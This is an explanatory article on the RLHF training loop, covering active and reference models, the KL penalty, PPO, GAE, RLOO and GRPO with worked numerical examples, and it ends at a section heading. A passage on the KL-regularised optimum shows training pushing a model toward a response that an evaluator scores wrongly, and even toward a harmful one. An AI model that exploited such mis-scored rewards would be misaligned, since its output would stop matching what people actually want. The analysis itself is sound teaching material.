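# The active model and the reference model in the RLHF training loop

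## The models in the loop and what each one does

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model, after its first training on large amounts of text, so that it writes responses people prefer. The model being trained is called the active model. It writes responses to a batch of prompts, an evaluator scores each response, and a training program changes the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. The cycle then repeats with the updated model. The reference model is a second copy, normally frozen at the start of RLHF, that doesn't write any responses. The training program uses its token probabilities as a baseline to measure how far the active model has moved.

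### From tokens to rewards

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary as the next one. A program draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until a token that marks the end comes up. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, write it: the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 make a response with probability 0.2. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which is easier to compute with. For a prompt x and a response y,

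log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

and in the example −0.693 − 0.693 − 0.223 = −1.609, the natural logarithm of 0.2.

The usual first step after pretraining is supervised fine-tuning. People write model answers to a set of prompts, and training raises the log-probability of each token in those answers. This teaches the model a good deal, but Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym. It also trains the model to imitate every demonstration, including bad ones.

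Reinforcement learning needs no demonstration, only a number for whatever the model happened to write. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, start from the average reward R over the model's own responses and derive the direction in which a small change of the weights θ raises it fastest:

∇J(θ) = E[ R · Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

The term ∇ log π_θ is the change of weights that makes a sampled token more probable. The update raises the probability of every token in a response in proportion to the response's reward. This is noisy because, when all rewards are positive, the update also raises the probability of bad responses, only by less. Programs therefore subtract a baseline, the expected reward, and use the difference, called the advantage. The update makes a token more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable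 if it is negative. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average update as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the sampled token, because ∇ log π_θ averages to zero over the model's own samples.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used in most early RLHF work, adds a clipping rule that removes the incentive to change a token's probability much based on a single batch.

### The cast

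A familiar description of the RLHF loop comes from the documentation for TRL, Hugging Face's training library. Its *PPO Trainer* page, in version 0.8.6, lists three stages. In the rollout, the language model generates a response to a prompt. In the evaluation, a function, a model or a person gives the prompt and response a single numerical score. In the optimisation, the program computes the log-probabilities of the response's tokens under both the model being trained, which the page calls the "active language model", and the reference model. It uses the difference as an additional reward signal when it trains the active model. Research papers mostly call the active model the "policy" or "actor".

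| Model | Weights during this training | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active model (π_θ) | Change with every update | Prompt and the tokens so far | Probabilities for the next token |
| Old policy (π_old) | Fixed for one batch, then overwritten | Prompt and the tokens so far | The batch's rollouts and the log-probabilities of their tokens |
| Reference model (π_ref) | Normally frozen throughout | Prompt and a finished response | Log-probability of each token in it |
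| Evaluator | Normally frozen; a checking program has none | Prompt and a finished response | A score |
| Critic | Change with every update | Prompt and part of a response | A prediction of the reward still to come |

The active model generates its tokens one after another, and this takes up most of the running time, according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026). The reference model processes a response that already exists, so it needs only one pass to compute the log-probabilities of all the tokens. Because the reference model is not trained, engineers often store it at lower numerical precision to save memory. Besta and colleagues put its pass in the second of their three stages (generation, assessment, training) and Hugging Face puts it in the third, but the computation is the same.

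The reference model enters the reward through one subtraction:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here r is the evaluator's score, and the logarithm is the log-ratio, which is positive when the active model gives the response a higher probability than the reference model does. The average log-ratio over responses from the active model is the KL divergence between the two models. The coefficient β sets how strongly divergence is penalized. The penalty is meant to keep the active model close to text on which the evaluator's scores are still reliable.

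The old policy is seldom a separate network. It is identical to the active model at the moment of sampling, and the two diverge when the program makes several updates from one batch. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* reproduces the settings for DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, in which each rollout stage yields 8,192 responses, split at random into 16 minibatches of 512. By the last minibatch, the program has changed the weights fifteen times since sampling, and all it keeps of the old policy is the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens. In the pseudocode in *PPO*, a set of study notes on TRL's trainer, the program clones the reference model once, before the loop, but records the sampler's log-probabilities anew for each batch. During the updates, it divides each token's new probability by its probability at sampling time to get the importance ratio.

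The critic supplies the baseline. The response is scored only once it is complete, but the update needs an advantage for each token, so the critic estimates the eventual reward from a partial response. Stiennon and colleagues kept the critic's weights entirely separate from the active model's, because updates to a shared network could damage the language model early in training. They initialised the critic with the reward model's weights. Shen and colleagues estimate that a critic as large as the active model roughly doubles memory and compute. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a later algorithm, has no critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their mean score as the baseline.

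### Evaluators, and how preferences become a score

The evaluator of classical RLHF is a reward model, itself a language model whose last layer, the one that would output token probabilities, gives way to a layer that outputs one number. Its training data are choices. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent absolute ratings, and that comparisons were nearly as useful. To get from choices to numbers, researchers use the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which makes the probability of a preference depend on a difference between two scores:

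P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to the Elo ratings of chess, where the gap between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice:

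loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

Suppose the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1. It predicts that people choose A with probability σ(1) = 0.73. If the labeler chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the labeler chose B, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the weights is larger.

Only differences enter the formula, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing, and the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues fixed it by shifting the scores until the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero. The formula also extends to more than two candidates. Ziegler and colleagues had people pick the best of four and used the exponential of the chosen score divided by the sum of all four exponentials, which for two candidates reduces to the σ above. (Their printed loss lacks the minus sign.)

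Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had labelers rank four to nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. When they shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because pairs from the same ranking are so similar. Keeping each prompt's pairs together during training fixed this. The resulting score is only a rough measure of human preference. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models had just under 70% accuracy in predicting the choices of labelers whose rankings they had not been trained on.

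A reward model is one of several kinds of evaluator. A verifier is a program that checks a response against something external, such as a known final answer or unit tests for code. A judging model is a language model that reads the response and scores it directly. Besta and colleagues distinguish this from the older practice in which a language model supplies preferences and a reward model learns from them. They also describe reward models that score the intermediate steps of a solution, which gives richer information but takes more resources.

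### How the arrangement arose

Christiano and colleagues trained agents, not language models, to play Atari games and move simulated robots. They showed people pairs of clips one to two seconds long and fitted a reward function to their choices while the agent was still learning. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The method maintained an agent and an estimate of the reward, but no frozen copy of the agent.

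Researchers added the reference model when they began applying RLHF to pretrained language models, whose existing abilities can be damaged by further training. Ziegler and colleagues started the active model as an exact copy of a version of GPT-2 and subtracted a penalty from its reward for diverging from the original. They credit this idea to earlier work by Jaques and colleagues. When they trained the model on 5,000 comparisons to steer the style of its text, people preferred its output to the untuned model's 86% of the time. Summarization went less well, because even with 60,000 comparisons the model learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the source. The labelers liked the results, possibly because copying made accuracy quick to check.

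Stiennon and colleagues returned to summarising with larger models and much closer supervision of the labelers. Their active model started from a supervised summariser, and the penalty now measured distance from that summariser instead of from the raw pretrained model. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a purely supervised model ten times the size.

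Ouyang and colleagues then applied the recipe to all kinds of instructions and produced InstructGPT. They used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, which used no human labels. Labelers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A 6-billion-parameter reward model scored active models of every size, because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. TRL builds on this line of work, and Hugging Face's *Trainer* page credits the structure of its PPO implementation to Ziegler and colleagues.

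Since 2025, much of the same loop has run on tasks with checkable answers instead of human preferences, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Besta and colleagues name DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3 and Kimi k1.5 as the prominent results. The cycle of writing, scoring and updating is unchanged, and software built for RLHF works for both. When a verifier replaces the reward model and GRPO removes the need for a critic, only the active model and the reference model remain of the four networks in InstructGPT's training. However, some reasoning systems that Besta and colleagues cite use learned reward models, and others have gone back to PPO with its critic.

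### Two uses of the word "reference"

The old policy and the reference model are both earlier states of the active model, and each is the denominator of a probability ratio. Their names get mixed up. Some texts call the old policy, which sampled the batch, the "reference policy." Conversely, *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025), a study of models learning addition, defines the usual penalty toward the pretrained model but labels that model π_old.

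The mix-up is harmless for the first batch, because all three sets of weights are still the same. The first updates change only the active model. When the next batch begins, the old policy takes on the active model's new weights, while the reference model keeps its original ones. *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) shows this in a numbered procedure for GRPO. Responses are sampled from π_old, which is also the denominator of the importance ratio. A separate penalty term multiplies the KL divergence from π_ref by β. Each iteration ends by overwriting π_old with the current weights, but π_ref never changes. During the thousandth iteration, the old policy is therefore at most one iteration behind the active model, while the reference model is about a thousand behind. *EditGRPO* (2025), which applies a variant of the algorithm to chest X-ray reports,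 has the same division and identifies its reference policy as the frozen base model.

The second example comes from the training measurements on the current version of Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* page. The page defines objective/kl as the divergence between the current policy and the reference policy, and policy/approxkl_avg as the divergence between consecutive policies, with an explicit warning that the two are not the same. The healthy values also differ. The ratio of current to old probabilities should stay around 1.0, and a value of 2.0 or 0.1 means that single updates are too drastic. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* recommends a divergence from the reference model between 0 and 10. A run can keep the ratio near 1.0 at every step and still leave that range, because many small moves in one direction add up to a large one. A penalty mistakenly measured against the old policy would not capture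 this drift, because it would start again from zero with each new batch.

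## One training cycle worked through with numbers

A cycle starts with a batch of prompts and ends with updated weights. In between, the program runs up to four networks over the same text. It computes some numbers once per batch and stores them, and recomputes others at every gradient step. The pseudocode below follows the PPO loop in *Lecture 4* of Lambert's course on RLHF.

```
π_ref ← frozen copy of π_θ                       # once, before the loop

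for each batch of prompts:
    π_old ← π_θ                                  # sampler gets the newest weights

    response ← sample from π_old
    old_logp ← log π_old of each sampled token   # stored
    ref_logp ← log π_ref of the same tokens      # stored; forward pass only
    score    ← evaluator(prompt, response)       # one number per response
    value    ← critic(prompt, response)          # one number per token, stored

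    reward   ← −β · (old_logp − ref_logp)        # one number per token
    reward[last token] += score

    advantage ← from reward and value            # fixed for this batch
    target    ← advantage + value

    repeat K times, for each minibatch:
        new_logp  ← log π_θ of the same tokens   # recomputed at every step
        ratio     ← exp(new_logp − old_logp)
        objective ← mean of min( ratio · advantage,
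                                 clip(ratio, 1−ε, 1+ε) · advantage )
        change θ to raise the objective
        change the critic to bring its predictions closer to target
```

The inner loop recomputes only the active model's log-probabilities and the critic's predictions and reuses everything else, so an extra gradient step needs no new responses. Lambert gives two to six passes over each batch as the usual range. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues with openly available models, making four passes over each batch of 512 responses. Training on a million responses therefore took about 1,950 cycles and 7,800 gradient steps.

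### From a sampled response to token rewards

This example uses a three-token response from a later cycle, when the active model has moved away from the reference model. The active model samples the tokens with log-probabilities −0.5, −1.0 and −0.2. The reference model then processes the same tokens in one forward pass and assigns them log-probabilities −0.7, −1.6 and −0.3. The second token therefore has a probability of 0.37 under the active model and 0.20 under the reference model. The evaluator scores the response at 1.0, β is 0.1, and the critic predicts 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 at the three positions.

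| Token | Active log-prob. | Reference log-prob. | Log-ratio | Token reward | Reward still to come | Critic | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.7 | 0.2 | −0.02 | 0.91 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −1.6 | 0.6 | −0.06 | 0.93 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.19 |

PPO needs a reward for every token. The usual method, which Shen and colleagues write out, gives each token a penalty of β times its log-ratio and adds the entire score at the last token. The third token therefore gets 1.0 − 0.01 = 0.99, and the first two get only their penalties. The three rewards add up to 0.91. This equals the score minus β times the summed log-ratio of 0.9, so spreading the penalty over the tokens doesn't change the total reward for the response.

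A reward model produces a number at every position, but the score is read at the end-of-text token because training gave meaning only to the number there. Huang and colleagues found that the numbers at other positions were almost always negative. If a response reaches the length limit without an end-of-text token, its score is undefined. Huang and colleagues replace it with −1, as they suspect Stiennon and colleagues did. This replacement also pushes the model towards finishing its summaries.

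At the start of the first cycle, the active model and the reference model are identical, so every log-ratio is zero and the same response would have token rewards of 0, 0 and 1.0. The two models begin to differ after the first gradient step, but PPO computes the token rewards when it samples the batch and then holds them fixed, so the penalty stays at zero until the second batch.

### Advantages

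The "reward still to come" at a token is the sum of its own reward and all later ones. This is 0.99 for the last token, −0.06 + 0.99 = 0.93 for the second and −0.02 + 0.93 = 0.91 for the first. Earlier rewards don't count, because a token cannot affect what came before it. The calculation also doesn't discount later rewards. Shen and colleagues explain that discounting guarantees finite sums in tasks that go on forever, while a response always ends.

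Subtracting the critic's prediction gives advantages of 0.41, 0.33 and 0.19. All three are positive, so the update makes all three tokens more probable. The second token already has the largest penalty, and the update will move its probability still further from the reference model's. With β = 0, the advantages would have been 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, so the penalty here reduces them but leaves them positive. If the score had been 0.5 instead of 1.0, the advantages would have been −0.09, −0.17 and −0.31, and the update would have made all three tokens less probable.

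This is the simplest form of the calculation. Most PPO programs use generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which also draws on the critic's predictions at later tokens. It starts from the one-step error δ, the amount by which a token's reward plus the critic's next prediction exceeds the critic's current one:

δₜ = rₜ + V(t+1) − V(t)

Aₜ = δₜ + λ · Aₜ₊₁

After the last token, V and A are both zero. In the example the errors are −0.02 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.08, −0.06 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.14, and 0.99 − 0.8 = 0.19. With λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel, and the recursion gives back 0.41, 0.33 and 0.19. These estimates are correct on average but noisy, since they depend on how one particular response turned out. With λ = 0 each token keeps only its own error, so the estimate is steadier but carries over the critic's mistakes. Huang and colleagues use λ = 0.95, which would give 0.38, 0.32 and 0.19.

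The critic's training target at each token is the advantage plus the value it predicted at sampling time. For λ = 1, this sum equals the reward still to come. The update therefore moves the critic's predictions from 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 towards 0.91, 0.93 and 0.99.

Many programs then whiten the advantages, shifting and scaling them to have mean zero and variance one over the batch. This keeps the gradients at a similar size from one batch to the next, but it can change the sign of an advantage. If the three tokens were the entire batch, the mean would be 0.31 and the last token's advantage would become negative, even though the response did better than the critic predicted at every position. In a batch of thousands of tokens, the mean depends little on any one response, and the sign shows whether a token's advantage is above the batch average.

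### Several gradient steps and the clip

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced the objective that PPO maximises in the inner loop. With ρ for the importance ratio and A for the advantage, it is

L(θ) = mean over tokens of min( ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε) · Aₜ ), where ρₜ = π_θ(yₜ) / π_old(yₜ)

The clip function replaces any ratio below 1−ε with 1−ε and any ratio above 1+ε with 1+ε. Schulman and colleagues suggest ε = 0.2, which gives limits of 0.8 and 1.2.

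At the first gradient step the weights haven't changed since sampling, so every ratio is 1 and the clip has no effect. The gradient is then the ordinary policy gradient, advantage times ∇ log π_θ. The ratios equal 1 only if the network gives the same probabilities each time it processes the same text, so Huang and colleagues switch off dropout, which randomly disables units during training.

Suppose that after a few steps the log-probability of the second token has risen from −1.0 to −0.7. Its probability has gone from 0.37 to 0.50, and its ratio is e^0.3 = 1.35. The unclipped term is 1.35 × 0.33 = 0.446 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.33 = 0.396. The minimum is the clipped term, which doesn't depend on the weights, so its gradient is zero and the token stops contributing to the update. The gradient became zero when the log-probability passed −0.82, where the ratio reaches 1.2, during the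 last step.

Taking the minimum makes the clip one-sided. The table compares ratios of 1.35 and 0.70 for a token with a positive advantage and a token with a negative advantage.

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect on this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.33 | 1.35 | 0.446 | 0.396 | 0.396 | No gradient |
| +0.33 | 0.70 | 0.231 | 0.264 | 0.231 | Gradient raises its probability |
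| −0.33 | 1.35 | −0.446 | −0.396 | −0.446 | Gradient lowers its probability |
| −0.33 | 0.70 | −0.231 | −0.264 | −0.264 | No gradient |

A token's gradient disappears only when its ratio has already moved past the clip limit in the direction that its advantage favors. If the ratio has moved the wrong way, perhaps because of updates for other tokens, the gradient remains and corrects it. The clip does not pull a ratio above 1.2 back down. It also does not guarantee that a ratio stays within the limit, because all tokens share the same weights and an update for one token can move another's ratio past it.

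Clipping made a large difference in the original PPO experiments. Schulman and colleagues compared objectives on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs of each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 gave an average of 0.82. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, because one task ended far below the random policy. These experiments trained small networks, with two layers of 64 units, from scratch, so they are weak evidence about a pretrained language model that is updated in much smaller steps. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that most of the problems PPO was designed to solve matter less in RLHF.

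The same experiments also tested a KL penalty in place of the clip, and the penalty's best score was 0.74. Its coefficient is also written β, but this penalty measured divergence from the old policy. It therefore limited each update, as the clip does, whereas the RLHF penalty limits total drift from the reference model. In the next cycle of the example, the sampler receives the new weights, which give the second token a log-probability of −0.7. The model with these weights becomes the old policy, so the token's ratio returns to 1 and the clip would let it rise by another 20%. The reference model still gives the token −1.6. If the active model samples the token again in the same context, the log-ratio to the reference is 0.9, up from 0.6, and the penalty is 0.09 instead of 0.06.

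### Advantages without a critic

Without a critic, the baseline can come from several responses to the same prompt. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), the method that Ahmadian and colleagues adapted to language models, uses for each response the mean reward of the others:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean of rⱼ over all j ≠ i

GRPO subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

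Every token in a response gets the same advantage. Suppose the model writes four responses to a prompt and β is zero, so rewards equal scores.

| Scores | RLOO advantages | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00, −0.33, −0.33, −0.33 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.67, 0.67, −0.67, −0.67 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| 0.51, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.010, −0.003, −0.003, −0.003 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
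| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Under RLOO, the successful response in the first row has a baseline of 0, the mean score of the three failures, and each failure has a baseline of one third. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the textbook behind Lambert's course, explains that leaving out a response's own score makes the baseline independent of that response, which keeps the gradient correct on average. Including the response's own score does little harm by itself. With four responses, the distance from the group mean is always three quarters of the RLOO advantage, so the update shrinks but keeps its direction.

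Dividing by the standard deviation changes more. The first and third rows have the same GRPO advantages, although in the third the best response is better by only 0.01. With a verifier that outputs 0 or 1 this cannot happen, but with a reward model such a small difference may be noise, and GRPO weighs it as heavily as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. Shen and colleagues trace several statistical biases of GRPO to this division. (The table uses the standard deviation in their formula, which divides by the number of responses. Common code divides by one less, which gives 1.5 and −0.5 in the first row.)

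When all four scores are equal, the model got every response right or every response wrong. Generating and scoring the responses took computation but didn't show which is better. The GRPO formula then gives zero divided by zero, so programs add a small constant such as 0.0001 to the denominator, which makes the result zero. Without the constant, the invalid result would spread into the weights.

When β is above zero, the last row needs a qualification because the two methods apply the penalty in different places. Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer* subtracts it from each response's score before computing the baseline, as PPO does before computing advantages. The three-token response above would therefore have a reward of 0.91. If four responses all score 1 but have summed log-ratios of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, their rewards are 0.91, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.97. The first has an advantage of −0.05 and the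 last two have 0.03 each, so the update favours the responses that stayed closer to the reference model.

GRPO leaves the scores alone and subtracts the penalty from the objective as a separate term:

L(θ) = mean over responses of [ mean over tokens of min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) · A ) ] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

In GRPO, the advantages are still zero when the scores are equal, so only the KL penalty, the last term of the loss, changes the weights. The program computes this penalty with the current weights, and the gradient passes through it. The penalty can therefore take effect from the second gradient step of the first cycle, whereas in PPO and RLOO it can't take effect until the second batch. Estimating the penalty from samples causes other problems, and many reasoning runs omit both the penalty and the reference model.

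Published versions also differ in how they define the ratio. Shen and colleagues write GRPO with one ratio per token, while the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) writes it with one ratio for the whole response, as Hugging Face does for RLOO. If the log-probability of each of three tokens rises by 0.1, every token has a ratio of 1.11, below the limit of 1.2, but the ratio for the whole response is e^0.3 = 1.35, above the limit. The same ε is therefore much stricter when applied to whole responses, and it gets stricter as they get longer.

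Response length matters again when the program averages the loss over tokens. GRPO as written above first averages within each response. In Lambert's example, this gives each token a weight of 0.20 in a five-token response and 0.10 in a ten-token response, which can discourage long answers. Averaging over all tokens in the batch weights them equally, but long responses then contribute more to the gradient, and the model may become wordier. A third option divides each response's summed loss by the same maximum length.

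Researchers still disagree about whether the critic is worth having. A critic can treat the tokens of one response differently, while RLOO and GRPO raise or lower the probabilities of all the tokens together, including those in a wrong step of a solution that reached the right answer. But the critic has to be accurate to do this. Shen and colleagues consider it unstable when rewards are rare or binary, as they are with verifiers. Hugging Face quotes *Back to Basics*, which claims that much simpler methods outperform PPO in RLHF. Besta and colleagues, however, cite VAPO, a reasoning system that keeps the critic and trains it in advance.

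GRPO removes the critic, not the reward model, although some sources, including *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), say it needs no reward model.

### What each model costs

Lambert counts about 14 GB for the weights of a model with seven billion parameters at 16-bit precision, and so 56 GB for the weights of PPO's four networks. A network in training also needs a gradient for every weight, and the usual optimiser, Adam, keeps two running averages for each. If all of these have the same precision as the weights, the network needs at least four times 14 GB, and often more, since programs tend to keep the averages at higher precision. Activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs, take additional memory.

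For computation, a convenient unit is one forward pass over the responses. Besta and colleagues estimate that a backward pass costs about twice as much as a forward pass, so a gradient step over the same text costs about three units. Generating the text costs roughly one unit in arithmetic, despite its longer running time. With four passes over each batch and four networks of equal size, the costs are approximately these:

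| Model | Computation per batch | Memory without activations |
|---|---|---|
| Active model | 1 to generate + 4 × 3 to train = 13 | 56 GB |
| Critic | 1 to predict + 4 × 3 to train = 13 | 56 GB |
| Reference model | 1 | 14 GB |
| Reward model | 1 | 14 GB |
| Total | 28 | 140 GB |

Removing the critic saves the most, 13 of the 28 units and 56 of the 140 GB. This is why GRPO and RLOO are attractive even where they learn no better than PPO. However, they need several responses per prompt, so a batch of 512 responses in groups of four covers 128 prompts, while PPO could cover 512. Replacing the reward model with a verifier saves another unit and 14 GB, although running unit tests uses resources that the table doesn't include.

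The reference model needs little computation but a good deal of memory. In a run with a verifier and no critic, it accounts for 1 of the 14 units of computation and 14 of the 70 GB of memory. Its computation stays this low only because the program stores its log-probabilities. Since the reference model is frozen, one pass per batch serves all the gradient steps, whereas recomputing would take four passes. Storing the log-probabilities takes little space, since 512 responses of 53 tokens, the length in Huang and colleagues' runs, need about 27,000 numbers. The program cannot compute the log-probabilities before training starts because the responses don't exist yet.

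The reference model and the reward model are idle between these passes, and neither needs gradients or optimiser averages, so engineers can move them elsewhere. For their largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, Huang and colleagues kept both in the computer's main memory instead of on the graphics processors. Besta and colleagues also describe running the two as separate services, which can process short responses while the active model is still generating long ones, so that part of their running time doesn't lengthen the cycle.

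Another way to save memory is to train an adapter, which removes the need for a second copy of the model. An adapter is a small set of extra trainable weights attached to a network whose own weights stay frozen, and Hugging Face's PPO trainer has an option to wrap the active model in one. Switching the adapter off turns the active model back into the model from before RLHF, which serves as the reference model. One 14 GB set of weights then serves both roles, and only the adapter needs gradients and optimiser averages. The reference pass still has to run, with the adapter off. If the supervised fine-tuning also used an adapter, switching all adapters off leaves the pretrained model, and the penalty pulls towards that instead of the fine-tuned model. Merging the fine-tuning adapter into the weights before RLHF begins avoids this.

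## What the penalty toward the reference model aims at

With the penalty included, training maximises the expected score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The argument is the same for every prompt, so the formulas below leave the prompt out:

J(π) = E[ r(y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The model that maximises this has an exact formula. To find it, write the divergence as an average log-ratio and take the factor −β outside the sum:

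J(π) = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ] )

The expression in square brackets in the second line is almost a probability distribution. Its values are never negative, but they don't add up to one. Dividing by their sum Z corrects this and defines a new distribution π*:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

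Replacing the bracket by Z · π*(y) gives

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The objective therefore has exactly one maximum, at π = π*. *DreOPD* (2026), a paper on flow-matching generators, gives the same proof and assumes bounded scores so that Z is finite. In *Lecture 10* of his course, Lambert calls π* the reward-tilted reference, because it is the reference model's probability for each response multiplied by exp(score/β) and rescaled. Training with the penalty moves the active model towards this distribution, which equals the reference model only if all scores are the same.

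### Three responses at three values of β

Suppose the reference model can write three responses to a prompt, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the evaluator scores them 0, 1 and 3. At β = 1, the weights are 0.70 × 1 = 0.70, 0.25 × 2.72 = 0.68 and 0.05 × 20.1 = 1.00. Dividing each weight by their sum, Z = 2.38, gives the probabilities in the table. For the last column, we assume that C's score is a mistake and that C is really worth 0.

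| β | A | B | C | Divergence from reference | Mean score | Mean true value if C is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 1.55 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 2.37 | 2.74 | 0.08 |

A model that always wrote C would have a mean score of 3. But its log-ratio would be log(1/0.05) = 3.0, so at β = 1 its objective would be close to zero, compared with 0.40 for the untrained reference model and 0.87 for the optimum.

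If C's score is a mistake, the mean true value is the probability of B. As β shrinks, this value rises from 0.25 to a peak of 0.31 near β = 1.5 and then falls, while the mean score keeps rising. A larger β therefore limits the harm a wrong score can do, but it also gives up most of the gain when the score is right. At β = 5, the mean score is only 0.53, although a response worth 3 may be available. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the score is right. If C were harmful, with a true value of −3, the mean true value would be 0.10 for the reference model and lower at every β, so the best choice would be not to train. A later section discusses how often real evaluators make such mistakes.

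Ziegler and colleagues measured how close PPO comes to the optimum, π*. They used a known score, a classifier's log odds that a text was a positive review, and estimated π* by sampling many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by exp(r/β). After two million training responses, their 124-million-parameter model scored well below the best value possible at its divergence from the reference model. Longer training closed most of the gap. They could make this comparison only at moderate divergences, because at larger ones π* consists mostly of text that the reference model almost never writes. The formula therefore describes the policy that training moves toward, and a run that stops early can end without getting close to it.

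### What the active model inherits

Since π* is a product, a response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its score. Exact zeros are rare because a language model's last layer gives every token some probability, but many responses have very small probabilities, which a high score can offset in the formula. If one response is a million times less probable than another under the reference model, the log of that ratio is 13.8, so at β = 0.1 a score advantage of about 1.4 makes the two equally probable in π*. Training may never reach π*, though, because the program can reinforce a response directly only after sampling it.

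The optimum also keeps any fault that the evaluator doesn't score. Suppose the reference model gives response B a probability of 0.20 with an invented citation and 0.05 without it, and the evaluator gives both versions a score of 1. Their ratio in π* is then 4 to 1 at every β. The evaluator has to score the two versions differently to remove the fault. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a score that makes π* exactly equal to the desired distribution: β times the log of the desired probability over the reference probability. In practice, nobody knows the desired distribution.

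The penalty depends only on probabilities. If the reference model gives one word probability 0.6 and another 0.3 at some position, and the active model swaps the two, this adds 0.21 to the divergence whether the words are "large" and "big" or "safe" and "unsafe". A harmless switch to an unusual dialect can increase the penalty far more than a dangerous change of one digit in a dose.

A reference model can also be overconfident. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) fixed the average behavior of a reference policy at 60% of optimal performance and varied only its spread. As the spread approached zero, the penalty and its gradients exploded, and learning slowed or stopped. These policies imitated expert demonstrations and were not language models, but the penalty formula is the same, so a small change away from a very confident reference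 produces a large log-ratio.

Much of this inheritance is intended. The penalty splits into two parts, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log π_ref(y)

H is the entropy, which is larger when probability is spread over more responses. The other term favours text to which the reference model assigns high probability. Ziegler and colleagues relied on both terms. In their style tasks, they asked labelers to judge only the style and used the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

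### The optimum as a Bayesian update

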